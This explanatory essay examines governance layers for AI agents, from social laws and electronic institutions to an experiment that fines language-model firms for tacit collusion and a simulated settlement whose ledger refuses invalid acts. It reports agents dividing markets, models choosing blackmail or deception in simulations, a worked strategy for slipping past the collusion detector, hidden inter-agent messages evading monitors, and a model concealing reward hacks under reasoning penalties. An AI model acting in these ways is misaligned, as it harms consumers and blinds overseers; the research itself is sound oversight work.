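# Governance Layers for AI Agents: Can Institutions and Deliberation Added to a Technical System Make Agents Socially Viable?

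## What a governance layer is and what it is asked to do

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can act over several steps with little human intervention. A governance layer is a set of rules, and the means of applying them, that sits outside the model and regulates what agents may do or what follows when they act. Monitors, fines, approval steps and public consultations can all serve as governance layers. Developers usually build the agent first, and they or others add the layer later. Whether a layer added later can make agents acceptable to the people who have to live with them is an open question. Researchers worked on early forms of this question long before language models existed.

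### The parts of an agent, and where a rule can sit

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual agent as a language model with scaffolding around it. A profile gives the agent its role. Memory holds the current exchange and, over the longer term, skills and past experiences. A planning component breaks a task into steps and revises them when something goes wrong. Tools let the agent search the web, run code or operate other software, and it communicates with people and other agents mostly in ordinary language. The harness is the software around the model that manages its context, tools and messages. The technical architecture is everything that makes the agent work: the model, tools, memory, communication protocols and permissions.

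Software agents have long been used to buy things. In *MASFIT*, Cuni, Esteva and colleagues built a system whose agents bid in several fish markets at once for remote buyers. For a simpler, invented example, suppose a café owner has an agent that orders coffee, milk and equipment online, and she wants it to ask her before spending more than €500 in a day. She is the agent's principal, the person it acts for. This rule could be put in five places.

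The model's developer can train in something like the €500 limit, so that the model tends to ask before it spends a lot. The model keeps that tendency wherever it is used, but the tendency is general, and no developer trains a model to follow one café's €500 limit. The owner can write the limit into the prompt, the instructions that the model reads before it starts work. This takes her a minute, but it doesn't block a €600 order if the model places one anyway. She can instead use permissions, such as a payment card that declines any single charge above €500 regardless of how the model interprets the rule, but two charges of €300 would both go through. A monitor, a separate program that adds up the day's orders, could catch those charges and suspend the agent for a week when the total passes the limit, but the café would already have bought the coffee. Finally, a group of people can set the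 rule. If the café belongs to a buying cooperative, the members can meet, agree on €500, and hear from the supplier who lost a sale when somebody cancelled an order. Their decision still reaches the agent only through training, a prompt, a permission or a monitor.

Training is not part of a governance layer, because it changes the model itself. A prompt-only constitution, meaning written rules in the agent's instructions with nothing to enforce them, is a borderline case. Permissions belong to the technical architecture and become part of a governance layer when someone sets them to apply a rule.

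### Regimentation and enforcement

Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which programs act in a shared environment, have names for the difference between the card and the monitor. Regimentation makes a forbidden action impossible to complete, while enforcement leaves it possible but detects it and attaches a consequence. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, a doctoral thesis on formal models of institutions, gives the example of a railway, where a barrier that keeps people without tickets off the platform is regimentation and a fine for boarding without a ticket is enforcement.

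Regimentation is often the stronger of the two where it is available, but someone has to be able to build the barrier, and the barrier allows no exceptions. King gives the example of a driver who needs to break the speed limit in an emergency. According to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible, and the mechanisms that do it prevent forbidden actions without forcing anyone to perform required ones. For example, the café's card can refuse a payment but cannot make the agent pay a bill on time.

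Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, adds a limit that applies when agents act on the physical world. A check between an agent and a boiler can block a command, but it cannot guarantee the room's temperature, because the weather, an error in the building model or the refusal itself may still push the temperature out of range. Ghoroghi therefore wants every refusal to leave the equipment under a certified fallback, with monitoring after every permitted command. Permitted commands also use up shared capacity, so a check applied to one request at a time encourages agents to race for what remains. Similarly, the two €300 orders get past the card because it checks each charge separately, while the rule applies to the total.

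Enforcement requires someone to notice the breach and a consequence that matters to the offender. Sanctions, Ghoroghi writes, "bite only insofar as agents value what the institution controls". A fine clearly matters to a person with a bank account, but for a language model it may be just a number in its next input. Only experiment can settle whether that number changes what the model does. The effect of a suspension is less doubtful, since it blocks the agent for as long as it lasts.

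*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) distinguishes norm enforcement by a single authority, by a subset of agents with policing powers, and by each agent on itself. Relying on training or a prompt alone means relying on self-enforcement.

### Institutional and deliberative layers

An institutional layer consists of roles, rules, monitoring, sanctions and appeals. In a deliberative layer, people or agents discuss, propose and vote on the rules. The cooperative's spending monitor and the officer who can lift a suspension are part of its institutional layer, and the meeting that chose the €500 figure is part of its deliberative layer. Either layer can exist alone, since a designer can write every rule without consulting anybody, and a meeting can pass rules that no program or official ever applies.

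King's thesis shows how they are connected. An agent that orders €600 of coffee breaks the rule. A member who announces a new limit of €1,000 without the required vote neither breaks the spending rule nor changes it, because only a valid vote counts as a change. Somebody has to build this distinction between valid and invalid changes into the software, or whoever can edit the configuration file sets the limit.

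Ghoroghi also asks how hard each rule should be to change. The proposal borrows from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who separated the choice of rules from choices made within them. A rule deserves special protection when the worst harm from letting the parties who are present amend it exceeds the worst harm from rigidity and delay. Harm from such amendments usually falls on people who are absent or not yet involved, such as a building's next tenants.

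### Social laws and electronic institutions

In the early 1990s, Stanford had a project to populate a planned building with about a hundred mobile robots, and members of the department would each program their own. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) uses this project as its example. Having a single programmer dictate every robot's behaviour was unrealistic, and having the robots negotiate or call a central controller at every encounter might overwhelm them. Shoham and Tennenholtz instead proposed a "social law" that designers fix in advance, such as keeping to the right. Formally, a social law is a set of constraints, each a pair (a, φ) that forbids action a in every state where the condition φ holds.

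They then proved how well such laws can work for robots on a grid of n × n cells. A crude law sends all the robots along one snaking route through every cell. This prevents collisions, but a trip to a nearby cell can take on the order of n² steps. A finer law, for robots that can detect others one cell away, sets up one-way lanes with first-come-first-served junctions and a fixed pattern of movement inside the blocks between the lanes. Provided there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a journey that takes a lone robot t steps can then be completed in t + 2n + o(n) steps, where the last term becomes negligible beside n as the grid grows. A journey of n steps therefore takes about three times as long. Stricter laws make the other robots more predictable but leave each robot fewer moves to choose from, so the designer has to balance the two. In the general model, finding a suitable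 law is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

The guarantee against collisions holds "provided that all programmers abide by the law". Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, pointed out that this is a large assumption when different people design the agents, since obeying may not be in an agent's interest. As a remedy, he studied stable laws, which agents have no reason to break. For two agents that each maximize their worst-case payoff, a stable law must at least ensure that, if the other agent obeys, no forbidden action guarantees an agent a higher payoff than its best permitted action does. Some encounters have no stable law, and finding one is intractable in general.

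Electronic institutions check every move, so they don't have to assume that agents will obey. Noriega's *Regulating Virtual Interactions* describes the standard example, the fish auction at Blanes in Catalonia, along with its computerised version. The auctioneer calls falling prices until a buyer says "mine", which commits the buyer to take the box and pay for it. No barrier can force a person to pay, so the auction house makes the commitment hold by checking buyers' credit before letting them bid.

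*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) introduced software that could run any institution of this kind from a written specification. Each agent that joins gets a "governor", a program belonging to the institution, and can communicate only through it. When an agent sends a message, its governor forwards it to a manager for that part of the proceedings. The manager checks the message against a graph of the conversation's possible states and the messages each state permits. Only valid messages reach their addressees. If a message is invalid, the governor notifies the sender that the action failed. In the paper's example, a double auction in which buyers and sellers both make offers, the manager rejects a buyer's bid for zero units at €18. Governors also keep a list of obligations, such as the duty to pay after accepting an offer.

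This is nearly pure regimentation. Designers fix the conventions beforehand, and nobody can change them while the institution runs. Noriega thought this was right for commerce but wrong for many other activities. Doctors following a hospital protocol need latitude in unusual cases, and public procurement involves discretion that no protocol removes. The auction also works because a bid has one meaning and the specification lists every legitimate message. Today's language-model agents communicate in ordinary sentences, which Bădică and colleagues note are prone to ambiguity, so a program that has to decide whether a paragraph amounts to a bid or an attempt at price-fixing can be wrong.

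### Layers as a map of AI governance

The word "layer" came into AI policy from descriptions of the internet. *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (Gasser and Almeida, 2017) places three layers between society and AI applications. The technical layer at the bottom covers data and algorithms, with principles such as auditability and fairness. The ethical layer above it provides grounds for criticising, for example, an insurance program that charges people more because of their age or gender. The social and legal layer on top creates institutions and allocates responsibility, for instance through a body that certifies AI systems. Gasser and Almeida expected standards to come early and legislation later, once applications had matured.

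Gasser and Almeida offer the model as a "helpful heuristic", and it maps subjects more than it describes a mechanism. Unlike a governor in the fish auction, which is running software that every bid passes through, their ethical layer has nothing passing through it, and they say little about how a principle there would come to bind a program in a layer below. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) uses infrastructure, logical and social layers, with no ethical layer. Sabbah and Uziel also concede that agents fit the scheme badly, because an agent combines the planning and tool use of the logical layer with actions in the social one.

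### What "socially viable" means

The literature has no settled definition of a socially viable agent or system of agents. Ghoroghi comes close to the idea in asking for rules under which self-interested agents "produce outcomes a society of humans can accept". The working sense here has four parts:

1. The agents keep to the rules.
2. The collective outcome is acceptable. This can fail while every agent obeys. If each café's agent stays under €500 and all of them pick the same cheapest supplier, the town may lose the others.
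3. Those affected can contest what happens. The supplier with the cancelled order can get reasons, an appeal and, if the appeal succeeds, a remedy.
4. All this lasts when conditions change. If the price of coffee doubles, a sensible limit becomes an obstacle, and someone has to be able to revise it.

Claims about governance layers differ in how much of this they cover. The weakest is that a layer improves behaviour on average, for example that agents overspend less often with a monitor than without one. A controlled comparison can support that claim, but rare disasters could still occur. A stronger claim is that a layer guarantees a stated property, as the traffic laws guarantee that no robots collide. This claim needs a proof or a mechanism that blocks the action, and the guarantee holds only under its assumptions. Esteva and colleagues' software can keep an invalid bid out of an auction,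 but buyers can still agree in advance not to compete and submit only valid bids. The most ambitious claim is that a layer makes a system viable as a whole. That would take evidence on all four parts, and an experiment that runs a fixed number of rounds under constant conditions cannot provide it for the fourth.

### Safety in the model or in its surroundings

People who design governance layers disagree about where safety has to come from. On one view, it must be built into the model. An outside rule covers only what its author foresaw and a monitor can see, whereas a model with good dispositions may also behave well in cases nobody listed. An agent bent on overspending will find the loophole of placing two €300 orders, and once the owner closes it, the agent will look for another. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to criticise and revise its own outputs against written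 principles, follows this approach.

The other view is that an agent's surroundings can make it safe, whatever the model is like. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue for moving safety guarantees from training to institutions that operate while the agents run. They give three reasons. First, training can leave a model with a goal its developers did not intend. Game-playing agents trained on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end learned to run right, and ignored the coin when experimenters moved it. Second, models under pressure may treat their instructions as non-binding. In simulations with 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, some chose blackmail or deception while acknowledging that this violated policy. Third, agents that behave well on their own can drift into collusion when they interact.

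The point about collusion is the most persuasive because it holds even if training succeeds completely. The other two support a governance layer but also give reasons to doubt that it would work. Nobody can know what will count as a punishment for a model without knowing what it is pursuing. Pierucci and colleagues could reply by drawing on their argument that almost any goal gives an agent reason to want resources and to keep operating, since fines and suspensions threaten both. But the same reasoning gives the agent a motive to deceive the monitor, and Pierucci and colleagues cite work on hidden messages between agents that standard monitors miss.

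Few people hold either view in its pure form. Pierucci and colleagues call training methods crucial and present institutions as a complement to them, and Ghoroghi says the same of rules instilled in training and rules applied at runtime. They leave open which of the two has to work when the other fails, and the answer affects how to test a layer. Someone relying on the layer would need to test it with badly behaved models, while someone relying on the model would need to see how it behaves with the layer switched off.

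## Fines and suspensions in a simulated market

Pierucci and colleagues tested their case for institutions in a companion paper (Bracale Syrnikov et al., January 2026). They had language models run competing firms in a simulated market, where earlier models had stopped competing and divided the products among themselves. Some firms had no rules, some had a prompt-only constitution that forbade collusion, and some faced an institution that could fine and suspend them. Collusion fell a great deal under the institution and hardly at all under the constitution. It is less clear how much of the drop came from the fines.

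### A market that two firms can divide

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) uses Cournot's model of competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. Two firms can both make products A and B. If together they put Q units of a product on the market in a round, each unit sells for 100 − Q/2 dollars. One firm makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other makes A for $50 and B for $40. Each firm is run by an agent that sees past prices and its own quantities, profits and market shares, but cannot message its rival. The agent keeps a file of plans and a file of insights, which it rewrites every round and reads in the next. The game lasts 50 rounds, but the agents don't know this. In theory, a known last round would prevent cooperation, because both firms would cheat in that round and, expecting this, also cheat in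 the round before, and so on back to the start.

If the two firms compete, they reach a Cournot-Nash equilibrium when neither can earn more by changing only its own quantities. Each then makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead stops making the product that costs it more, it becomes the only seller of its remaining product. It makes 60 units and sells them at 70, with a profit of 30 on each, so it earns 1,800 a round. Each firm gains about 356 a round, while buyers get fewer units at a higher price.

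This division of markets can last without any agreement. A firm that re-entered its rival's market with 20 units would push the price there down to 60 and earn an extra 200 that round, while the rival would lose 600. If the rival responded by competing in both markets from then on, the first firm would earn 356 less in every later round than if it had stayed out. Re-entering pays only for a very impatient firm, one that values each round at less than about 36% of the round before.

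Lin and colleagues found that agents often divided the market, even when their costs differed only slightly, at 49 and 50. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up with all the sales of one product, and consumer surplus (the gap between what buyers were willing to pay and what they did pay) was about 73% of its competitive level. One GPT-4.1 firm wrote itself a reminder to watch for "sudden retaliation" from the competitor. Lin and colleagues report that firms stayed out of markets they had left, and take this as a sign that the models understood the threat, although one Claude 3.7 Sonnet firm wrote in its notes that it was considering going back. However, agents were told in the prompt that making very little of a product, "or even none", could be justified if it brought more profit, which may have contributed to these results.

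### Three regimes

Pierucci and colleagues reran this market with three models from 2025 (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The two firms used the same model in three of the six configurations and different models in the other three. The researchers ran 15 games per configuration under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. The prompts differed only in a block headed "market governance".

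Ungoverned firms had no such block. Under the second regime, the block held a short constitution that prohibited coordinating with a competitor to restrict output, specialising in some products while ceding others, and limiting production to raise prices. The constitution also contained an instruction for each firm to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit, and a warning that its decisions "may be monitored". There was no monitoring, and an agent that ignored the text could see from the next round's history that nothing had happened.

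Under the third regime, the block contained a new notice each round from an institution that actually monitored the market and could fine the firms.

### How the institution works

The institution starts with a manifest, a machine-readable file that the software publishes before the agents make any decisions. The manifest contains a governance graph, which sets out the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. It also specifies which evidence leads to which move and how large each fine is. The software that runs the institution can do only what the manifest declares. A cryptographic hash, which changes if anyone edits the file, identifies the version in force. Electronic institutions also ran from a written specification, but their software blocked invalid messages. This institution lets firms choose their quantities and applies consequences afterwards.

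Pierucci and colleagues write the rules in a grammar that the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published in 1995. Its name, ADICO, stands for the parts of a complete rule: attribute, deontic, aim, condition and "or else". The experiment uses a version that adds an object. One of its central rules looks like this:

| Part | Meaning | Content of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | who has to follow the rule | any firm in the market |
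| Deontic | must, may or must not | must |
| Aim | the action | choose independently |
| Object | what the action concerns | the quantities it produces |
| Condition | when the rule bites | the Oracle finds evidence of collusion in public market data |
| Or else | the consequence | the firm moves from "active" to "warning" |

The Oracle, which detects collusion, is an ordinary program with no language model. It checks the firms' quantities for four patterns: both firms changing output in the same direction at once, their quantities staying unusually close together for several rounds, a product's sales concentrating in one firm, and a firm specialising in one product. When the figures cross a threshold, the Oracle opens a case that names the rule and the evidence. Pierucci and colleagues chose thresholds to keep false alarms rare, and accepted that the Oracle would miss some collusion in the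 early rounds.

A small decision program in the manifest then receives the case, looks up the firm's current state and requests a move. The Controller checks that the manifest permits this move from this state and that no waiting period applies. If so, it carries out the move. The first step is a warning with no fine. The next steps are fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of 200 dollars. The last step is suspension, which sets the firm's production to zero for a fixed time, such as five rounds. The fines are enforcement in the sense used earlier, and suspension is regimentation. Suspension has a drawback in a market of two firms, because the remaining firm becomes the only seller of both products until its rival returns.

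Firms can also recover from penalties. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm that spreads its production for two rounds in a row earns a credit, which it can use to lower its fine by one level. It can hold at most three credits, and they decay over time. It gets no relief while one firm still dominates a product's sales. The graph has no appeal process, so a firm that specialised simply because one product is cheaper for it to make cannot argue this in its defence and can only diversify and wait.

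The Controller records every case and every move, including moves it refused, in an append-only log. Each entry includes the manifest's hash, so an auditor can replay a run and check which version of the rules produced a given fine.

The agents read a summary of all this in their notices. One notice to a GPT-5 Mini firm listed its penalty rate of 100% of profits, the $3,028.20 it had paid so far and the two clean rounds it needed for relief. It also included advice to "diversify across commodities" and the other firm's status. The notices named the kinds of behaviour being monitored, but the ones in the paper do not give the thresholds.

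### What a fine has to cost

The institution should deter a firm that cares only about profit. Pierucci and colleagues express this as the condition pS ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is the extra profit per round from collusion, p is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, and S is the firm's expected loss from fines and suspension if it is sanctioned. When the condition holds, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, so the firm has no financial reason to collude.

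With the costs and demand given above, Δπ is about 356. If the Oracle detects a division half the time, the sanction has to reach about 711. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which is too low. A 75% fine is 1,350, which is more than enough.

| Fine | Cost to a firm earning 1,800 | Lowest detection chance that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 630 | 56% |
| 75% | 1,350 | 26% |
| 100% | 1,800 | 20% |

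This is only an illustration, since the 50% chance is an assumption and the agents often missed the ideal quantities, but it shows how much deterrence depends on detection. Suspension is far harsher than any fine. A firm that loses five rounds of competitive profit gives up about 7,200, so even a 5% chance of suspension would be enough to deter it.

The condition also assumes that the Oracle never punishes firms that compete. If it sometimes does, deterrence depends on how much more likely a firm is to be sanctioned when it colludes than when it competes. If the Oracle fines firms that divide the market half the time and competing firms a fifth of the time, the sanction has to reach about 1,185, instead of 711 without mistaken fines. This is a good reason to keep false alarms rare, even if that means missing some collusion.

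### What happened in the runs

The main outcome is a collusion tier, which runs from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) and combines two measures. Concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which for two firms runs from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly. Specialisation is the coefficient of variation of a firm's output, the standard deviation across its two products divided by the average. Pierucci and colleagues compare each measure with its value in the Cournot-Nash equilibrium, because firms with different costs specialise somewhat even when they compete. A run counts as severe if, for example, specialisation is more than 150% above the competitive level or concentration is more than 80% above it. In the example above, complete division puts specialisation 267% and concentration 86% above their competitive levels.

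| Result over 90 runs | No governance | Prompt-only constitution | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion (tier 3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The institution lowered the mean tier in all six configurations, including the pairs of different models. Runs with the same model resemble one another, so the more cautious statistical test treats each configuration as a single observation. That test gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest that six pairs can produce in a two-sided test of this kind. The six configurations are not fully independent either, because they are combinations of three models.

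The constitution's effect differed between models, which the averages obscure. For two Grok-4 Fast firms it lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40, a sizeable improvement. For two GPT-5 Mini firms it was followed by a rise from 2.93 to 3.60. The text could evidently affect behaviour, but not reliably. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions "do not reliably bind under optimisation pressure". The data fit that conclusion, though the study tested only one short text on small models whose main instruction was to make money. A longer constitution, or one that said plainly what to do when profit and fair competition conflict, might have worked better.

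The institution issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. The Controller refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not gone on long enough. In 81 of the 90 runs at least one firm received a warning or a sanction, and on average the first took effect around round five. The threat alone was therefore seldom enough, although the deterrence condition suggests it would be for firms that understood the rules and expected to be caught. More often, agents started to divide the market, got a warning or a fine, and then changed their behavior. In nearly a quarter of the runs they still ended up in tier 3 or 4.

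With governance, profits were 16% lower, while the share of runs with severe collusion fell by almost nine tenths. Fines, which averaged nearly five per run, account for part of the drop in profits. They would make up about 950 of the 13,014 dollars lost if each were the minimum of 200 dollars, and about half if each were 1,442 dollars, the size of the latest penalty in the GPT-5 Mini notice. We therefore can't infer from the lower profits how much buyers gained, and Pierucci and colleagues report neither prices nor consumer surplus for their runs.

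### Whether the fines reduced collusion

Two of the Oracle's four signals, concentration and specialisation, are also used to calculate the collusion tier, which is the measure of success. A firm that wants to avoid fines has to lower these numbers, and doing so lowers the tier whether or not competition improves.

Concentration and specialisation can fall while buyers are no better off. Suppose each firm makes 38 units of its cheap product and 22 of its expensive one. Total output of each product is then 60 and the price is 70, the same as when the firms divide the market. Each firm earns 1,580, 136 more than under competition. But concentration and specialisation are both slightly below their competitive levels, so the run would score tier 0. The signal for similar quantities would not detect this strategy either, because the gap between the firms is about as wide as under competition.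 The signal for simultaneous changes might, but only if both firms cut their output at the same time. Nothing in the paper shows that agents found this strategy, but the tier could not have revealed it if they had.

The measure can also err in the other direction. According to Pierucci and colleagues, agents in the first version of Lin and colleagues' experiment often settled on quantities of about 80 and 5. If both firms do this, each product sells for 57.50, which is cheaper than under Cournot-Nash competition, and each firm earns slightly less than it would by competing. The tier would still be 4. Similarly, Lin and colleagues found that many newer models divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers. Some of the severe collusion that the institution prevented might therefore not have harmed buyers.

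The rule requires firms to choose independently, but the Oracle cannot observe how a firm chooses. It instead looks for patterns in the firms' quantities that suggest collusion. Independent firms can produce these patterns by accident, and colluding firms can learn to avoid them. This is a familiar problem with any measure that is policed.

Information is another possible explanation. Besides fines, firms under the institution received a notice every round with their status, their rival's status and how to recover. No regime in the experiment had the notices without fines, or fines without advice. The constitution partly fills this gap, since it also included an instruction not to specialise and mostly failed, but its text was the same in every round. A notice such as "under review until round 11" responds to what the firm has just done, and a model might follow that sort of feedback even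 if no money were at stake. Pierucci and colleagues attribute the change to "incentives and public governance context" together, and the data don't support a more specific claim. A regime with identical notices and imaginary fines would have been easy to add and would have separated the effect of the information from that of the fines.

The institution also had the advantage of being tuned in advance. Pierucci and colleagues first tried a small set of candidate designs in this same market and dropped those that failed to reduce severe division. They checked the best ones on a second family of models, then varied the size of the fines, the timing of credits and other settings around the design they had chosen. They describe no similar search for a better constitution. They did fix the design before collecting the final results from new runs, so they could not have fitted it to those results.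 But the 35% fine and the two-round credit may be suited to this market's demand curve and costs, and a different market may need more tuning.

Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They note that their market is narrow, with two firms, no contracts and no firms entering or leaving, and that firms may game fixed thresholds. They want to test markets with three or more firms and agents that can talk to each other. To counter gaming, they propose that designers attack their own institution to find loopholes, use the log to see what went wrong, and publish a corrected manifest. This is sensible, and easier with a manifest than with rules hidden in code, but it depends on someone noticing the loophole. Two firms producing 38 and 22 units would leave no violations in the log, and an auditor would have to look at prices to suspect anything.

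They also argue that the same graph could govern auctions, shared resources or online forums if designers replaced the detectors. The escalating warnings and fines would probably carry over. Detection is the difficult part, however, and this market is close to the easiest case because every quantity is public and the competitive outcome can be calculated.

### Penalties and concealment

The Oracle reads quantities, not the agents' notes, so a firm gains nothing by hiding its plans. Evidence from Google gives designers a reason to be careful about trying to catch the 38-and-22 strategy by having a monitor also read the plans file and fining firms for what they write there.

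Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from Google's released models, in which a penalty also affected the model's written reasoning. The concern was reward hacking, where a model earns a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the finding and notes that Gemini models control the content of their reasoning better than OpenAI's models do, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

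Google's finding concerns training, not a governance layer at runtime. Training changes a model over many updates, whereas the firms' models in the market stayed fixed, so the firms could adapt only through their notes and the history in their prompts. An agent that pays a few fines in one game has much less opportunity to learn concealment. But Pierucci and colleagues also propose using the institution's cases and sanctions as a reward signal for training future agents. Governance would then no longer be separate from training, and training would reward any pattern the Oracle failed to catch.

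## A simulated settlement whose ledger refuses invalid acts

The fines in the Cournot market could work only if the models responded to them. Regimentation should not have this weakness, because it blocks a forbidden action no matter which model attempts it. Designers tend to infer this from a diagram that shows the check outside the model, but Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) tested it experimentally in *Where Reliability Lives*. They built a simulated mining settlement with a strict record of everything that happens there. Some experiments changed the inhabitants and kept the institution the same, and others did the reverse.

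The institution's basic guarantees held every time the inhabitants changed. But when its evidence lacked one detail, it blamed an innocent person in 41% of sabotage cases.

### One official history

In the settlement of Copperhollow, inhabitants draw water and dig, haul and deposit ore. The simulation computes physical events deterministically from the state of the world, so a mine face collapses when the load on it passes a threshold. An append-only ledger holds the official history. When an inhabitant attempts an act, the institution checks it against the actual state of the simulated world, regardless of who the inhabitant is or what it believes. If the act is valid, it enters the ledger. Otherwise it has no effect, and the inhabitant receives a machine-readable reason, for example that the ore it wants to haul is already at its destination.

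In most of the experiments, the inhabitants are deterministic programs with no language model. Each program stores "beliefs", which are statements it uses to choose its next action, and records where each one came from. But the programs don't consider a belief's source when they act on it, and when the ledger refuses an action, they never use that refusal to decide what to try next. These two gaps explain much of what follows.

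Marsden and colleagues fixed five properties before they changed the inhabitants:

1. There is one accepted history, which never splits into rival versions.
2. The institution refuses every invalid act and gives a machine-readable reason.
3. The institution's record is enough to reconstruct every inhabitant's duties.
4. The institution never accepts the same piece of work twice.
5. It never accepts a claim to have completed a duty when the world's own record contradicts the claim.

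All five concern what the institution accepts, so a settlement whose inhabitants sat idle all week would satisfy them all.

### Changing the inhabitants

Each program normally filters its observations and stores only some of them. Marsden and colleagues removed this filter, and over a simulated week the stores grew to about 44,000 beliefs, compared with about 800 in normal runs. The inhabitants became much less capable, and accepted acts fell from about 17 a week to 6. The settlement already drew too little water with the filter, and the shortfall was worse without it. The five properties held, but no inhabitant attempted an invalid act in any of these runs, so the runs could not test whether the ledger would refuse one.

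The researchers also stopped the programs in the middle of a task and started new ones ten simulated minutes later. The new programs got their duties from the institution's record, and the first accepted act came ten minutes after the restart. The institution did not accept any work twice in any of the three runs.

Other runs showed the problems that the programs' two gaps can cause. During a sleep phase, the programs form new hypotheses from what they have stored. In each of three runs, an inhabitant acted on a false hypothesis that a delivered lot of ore was still lying loose, and the institution refused more than 800 attempts to haul it. More informative refusals did not reliably help. In a set of runs where inhabitants competed for a reserved resource, those given specific reasons completed 16 acts, while those given only a generic failure signal completed 24. The programs contain no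 explicit code for acting on the reasons, and Marsden and colleagues could not explain the difference.

A panel of agents running on a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then replaced all five programs. The panel had no memory of its own and saw only what the institution disclosed, so a restart erased all the information it had. Over 12 runs, the panel made 2,581 claims to have completed a duty, all of them true. The institution accepted no duplicate work, even after restarts.

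The panel had 321 to 429 accepted acts in a quiet week, compared with 16 to 18 for the programs. Marsden and colleagues do not treat this difference as a sign of greater skill, because the panel reacted to events while the programs followed a rota. The panel also did better when another inhabitant had reserved a resource it wanted. It tried to use the reserved resource once in each of two runs and three times in the third, then left it alone, while the programs tried about 41 times per run. Before the experiment, Marsden and colleagues had named this comparison as the most dangerous to their own design. They do not claim that the model stopped because it understood the refusal, since its slower pace might also explain the result.

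In the last of these experiments, the researchers sent all five deterministic programs the same false report at the same minute, about an ore lot that had never existed. Some programs were set to trust the source, some were set to distrust it, and some took in the report without any check. The programs that distrusted the source rejected the report and wasted no effort on it. The others accepted it and spent the week trying to act on it, making roughly 900 attempts per run. The institution refused all 5,455 attempts.

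The ledger therefore kept the falsehood out of the official history, but only the distrust setting corrected the inhabitants and saved their effort. Distrust is crude, however, because it depends on the source and would also have kept out a true report. Marsden and colleagues did not run this experiment with the language model, so it is unknown whether the model would have given up after a few refusals, as it did with the reserved resource.

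### Changing the evidence

For the experiments on the institution, Marsden and colleagues kept the deterministic programs but changed the scenario. Saboteurs cut the supports of a mine face at night, the face collapses days later, and a tribunal decides who was responsible. The tribunal works through a fixed list of evidence, looking first for a witness to the sabotage, then for tool marks, and then for signs of other causes such as poor maintenance. It can also leave a case unexplained. The simulation records the true cause, so the researchers could score every verdict against it.

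Tool marks are good evidence of sabotage, but an examiner looks closely for them only if the inhabitants did not already believe that the face was failing. Skipping the close look is sensible when a face has been wearing out for weeks, but sabotage also produces a warning between the night of the cut and the collapse. If a belief holds only the latest reading, the tribunal cannot distinguish a slow decline from an overnight change from sound to failing. Marsden and colleagues compared the tribunal with and without a rule that each of these beliefs must also include the reading it replaced. With the rule, the examiner goes back to look for marks if the readings show a sudden jump.

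| 107 verdicts on sabotaged faces | Correct | Unexplained | Innocent person blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 35 | 28 | 44 |
| With the rule | 75 | 28 | 4 |

The tribunal turned 40 false accusations into correct verdicts. Greater caution does not explain the improvement, because the number of unexplained cases stayed the same. Both versions ran from the same 11 starting points. Results improved from six of them and stayed the same from the other five.

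The researchers then deleted some of the earlier readings to see whether anyone watching the tribunal would notice. With three quarters of the readings intact, it still blamed an innocent person in only 4 of 102 cases. With half or fewer intact, it did so in 39, though the sharpness of this jump is an artefact of how the experiment selected readings for deletion. The tribunal produced as many verdicts as before, left as many cases unexplained and passed the same behavioural checks. One health indicator, which measured whether verdicts had sufficient grounds, even improved. The clear sign of trouble was that the count of sudden alarms inside the mechanism that used the readings dropped from 35 to zero, and an operator would have had to know in advance that this number mattered.

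Beliefs could also mislead the tribunal. When Marsden and colleagues took away its access to what the inhabitants believed, correct verdicts rose from 70 to 75 of 102 and false accusations fell from 4 to zero, although all of this improvement came from a single starting point. The harm was much clearer when the researchers made tool marks harder to read:

| Readable tool marks | With beliefs: correct / unexplained / innocent blamed | Without beliefs: correct / unexplained / innocent blamed |
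|---|---|---|
| All | 70 / 28 / 4 | 75 / 27 / 0 |
| Half | 35 / 37 / 30 | 39 / 63 / 0 |
| None | 0 / 42 / 60 | 0 / 102 / 0 |

With no readable marks, the tribunal had no basis for a correct verdict. It left every case unexplained when it had no access to beliefs, but blamed someone innocent in 60 cases when it did. Marsden and colleagues had predicted that as evidence worsened, the tribunal would become less decisive before it became less accurate. This happened only when it had no access to beliefs.

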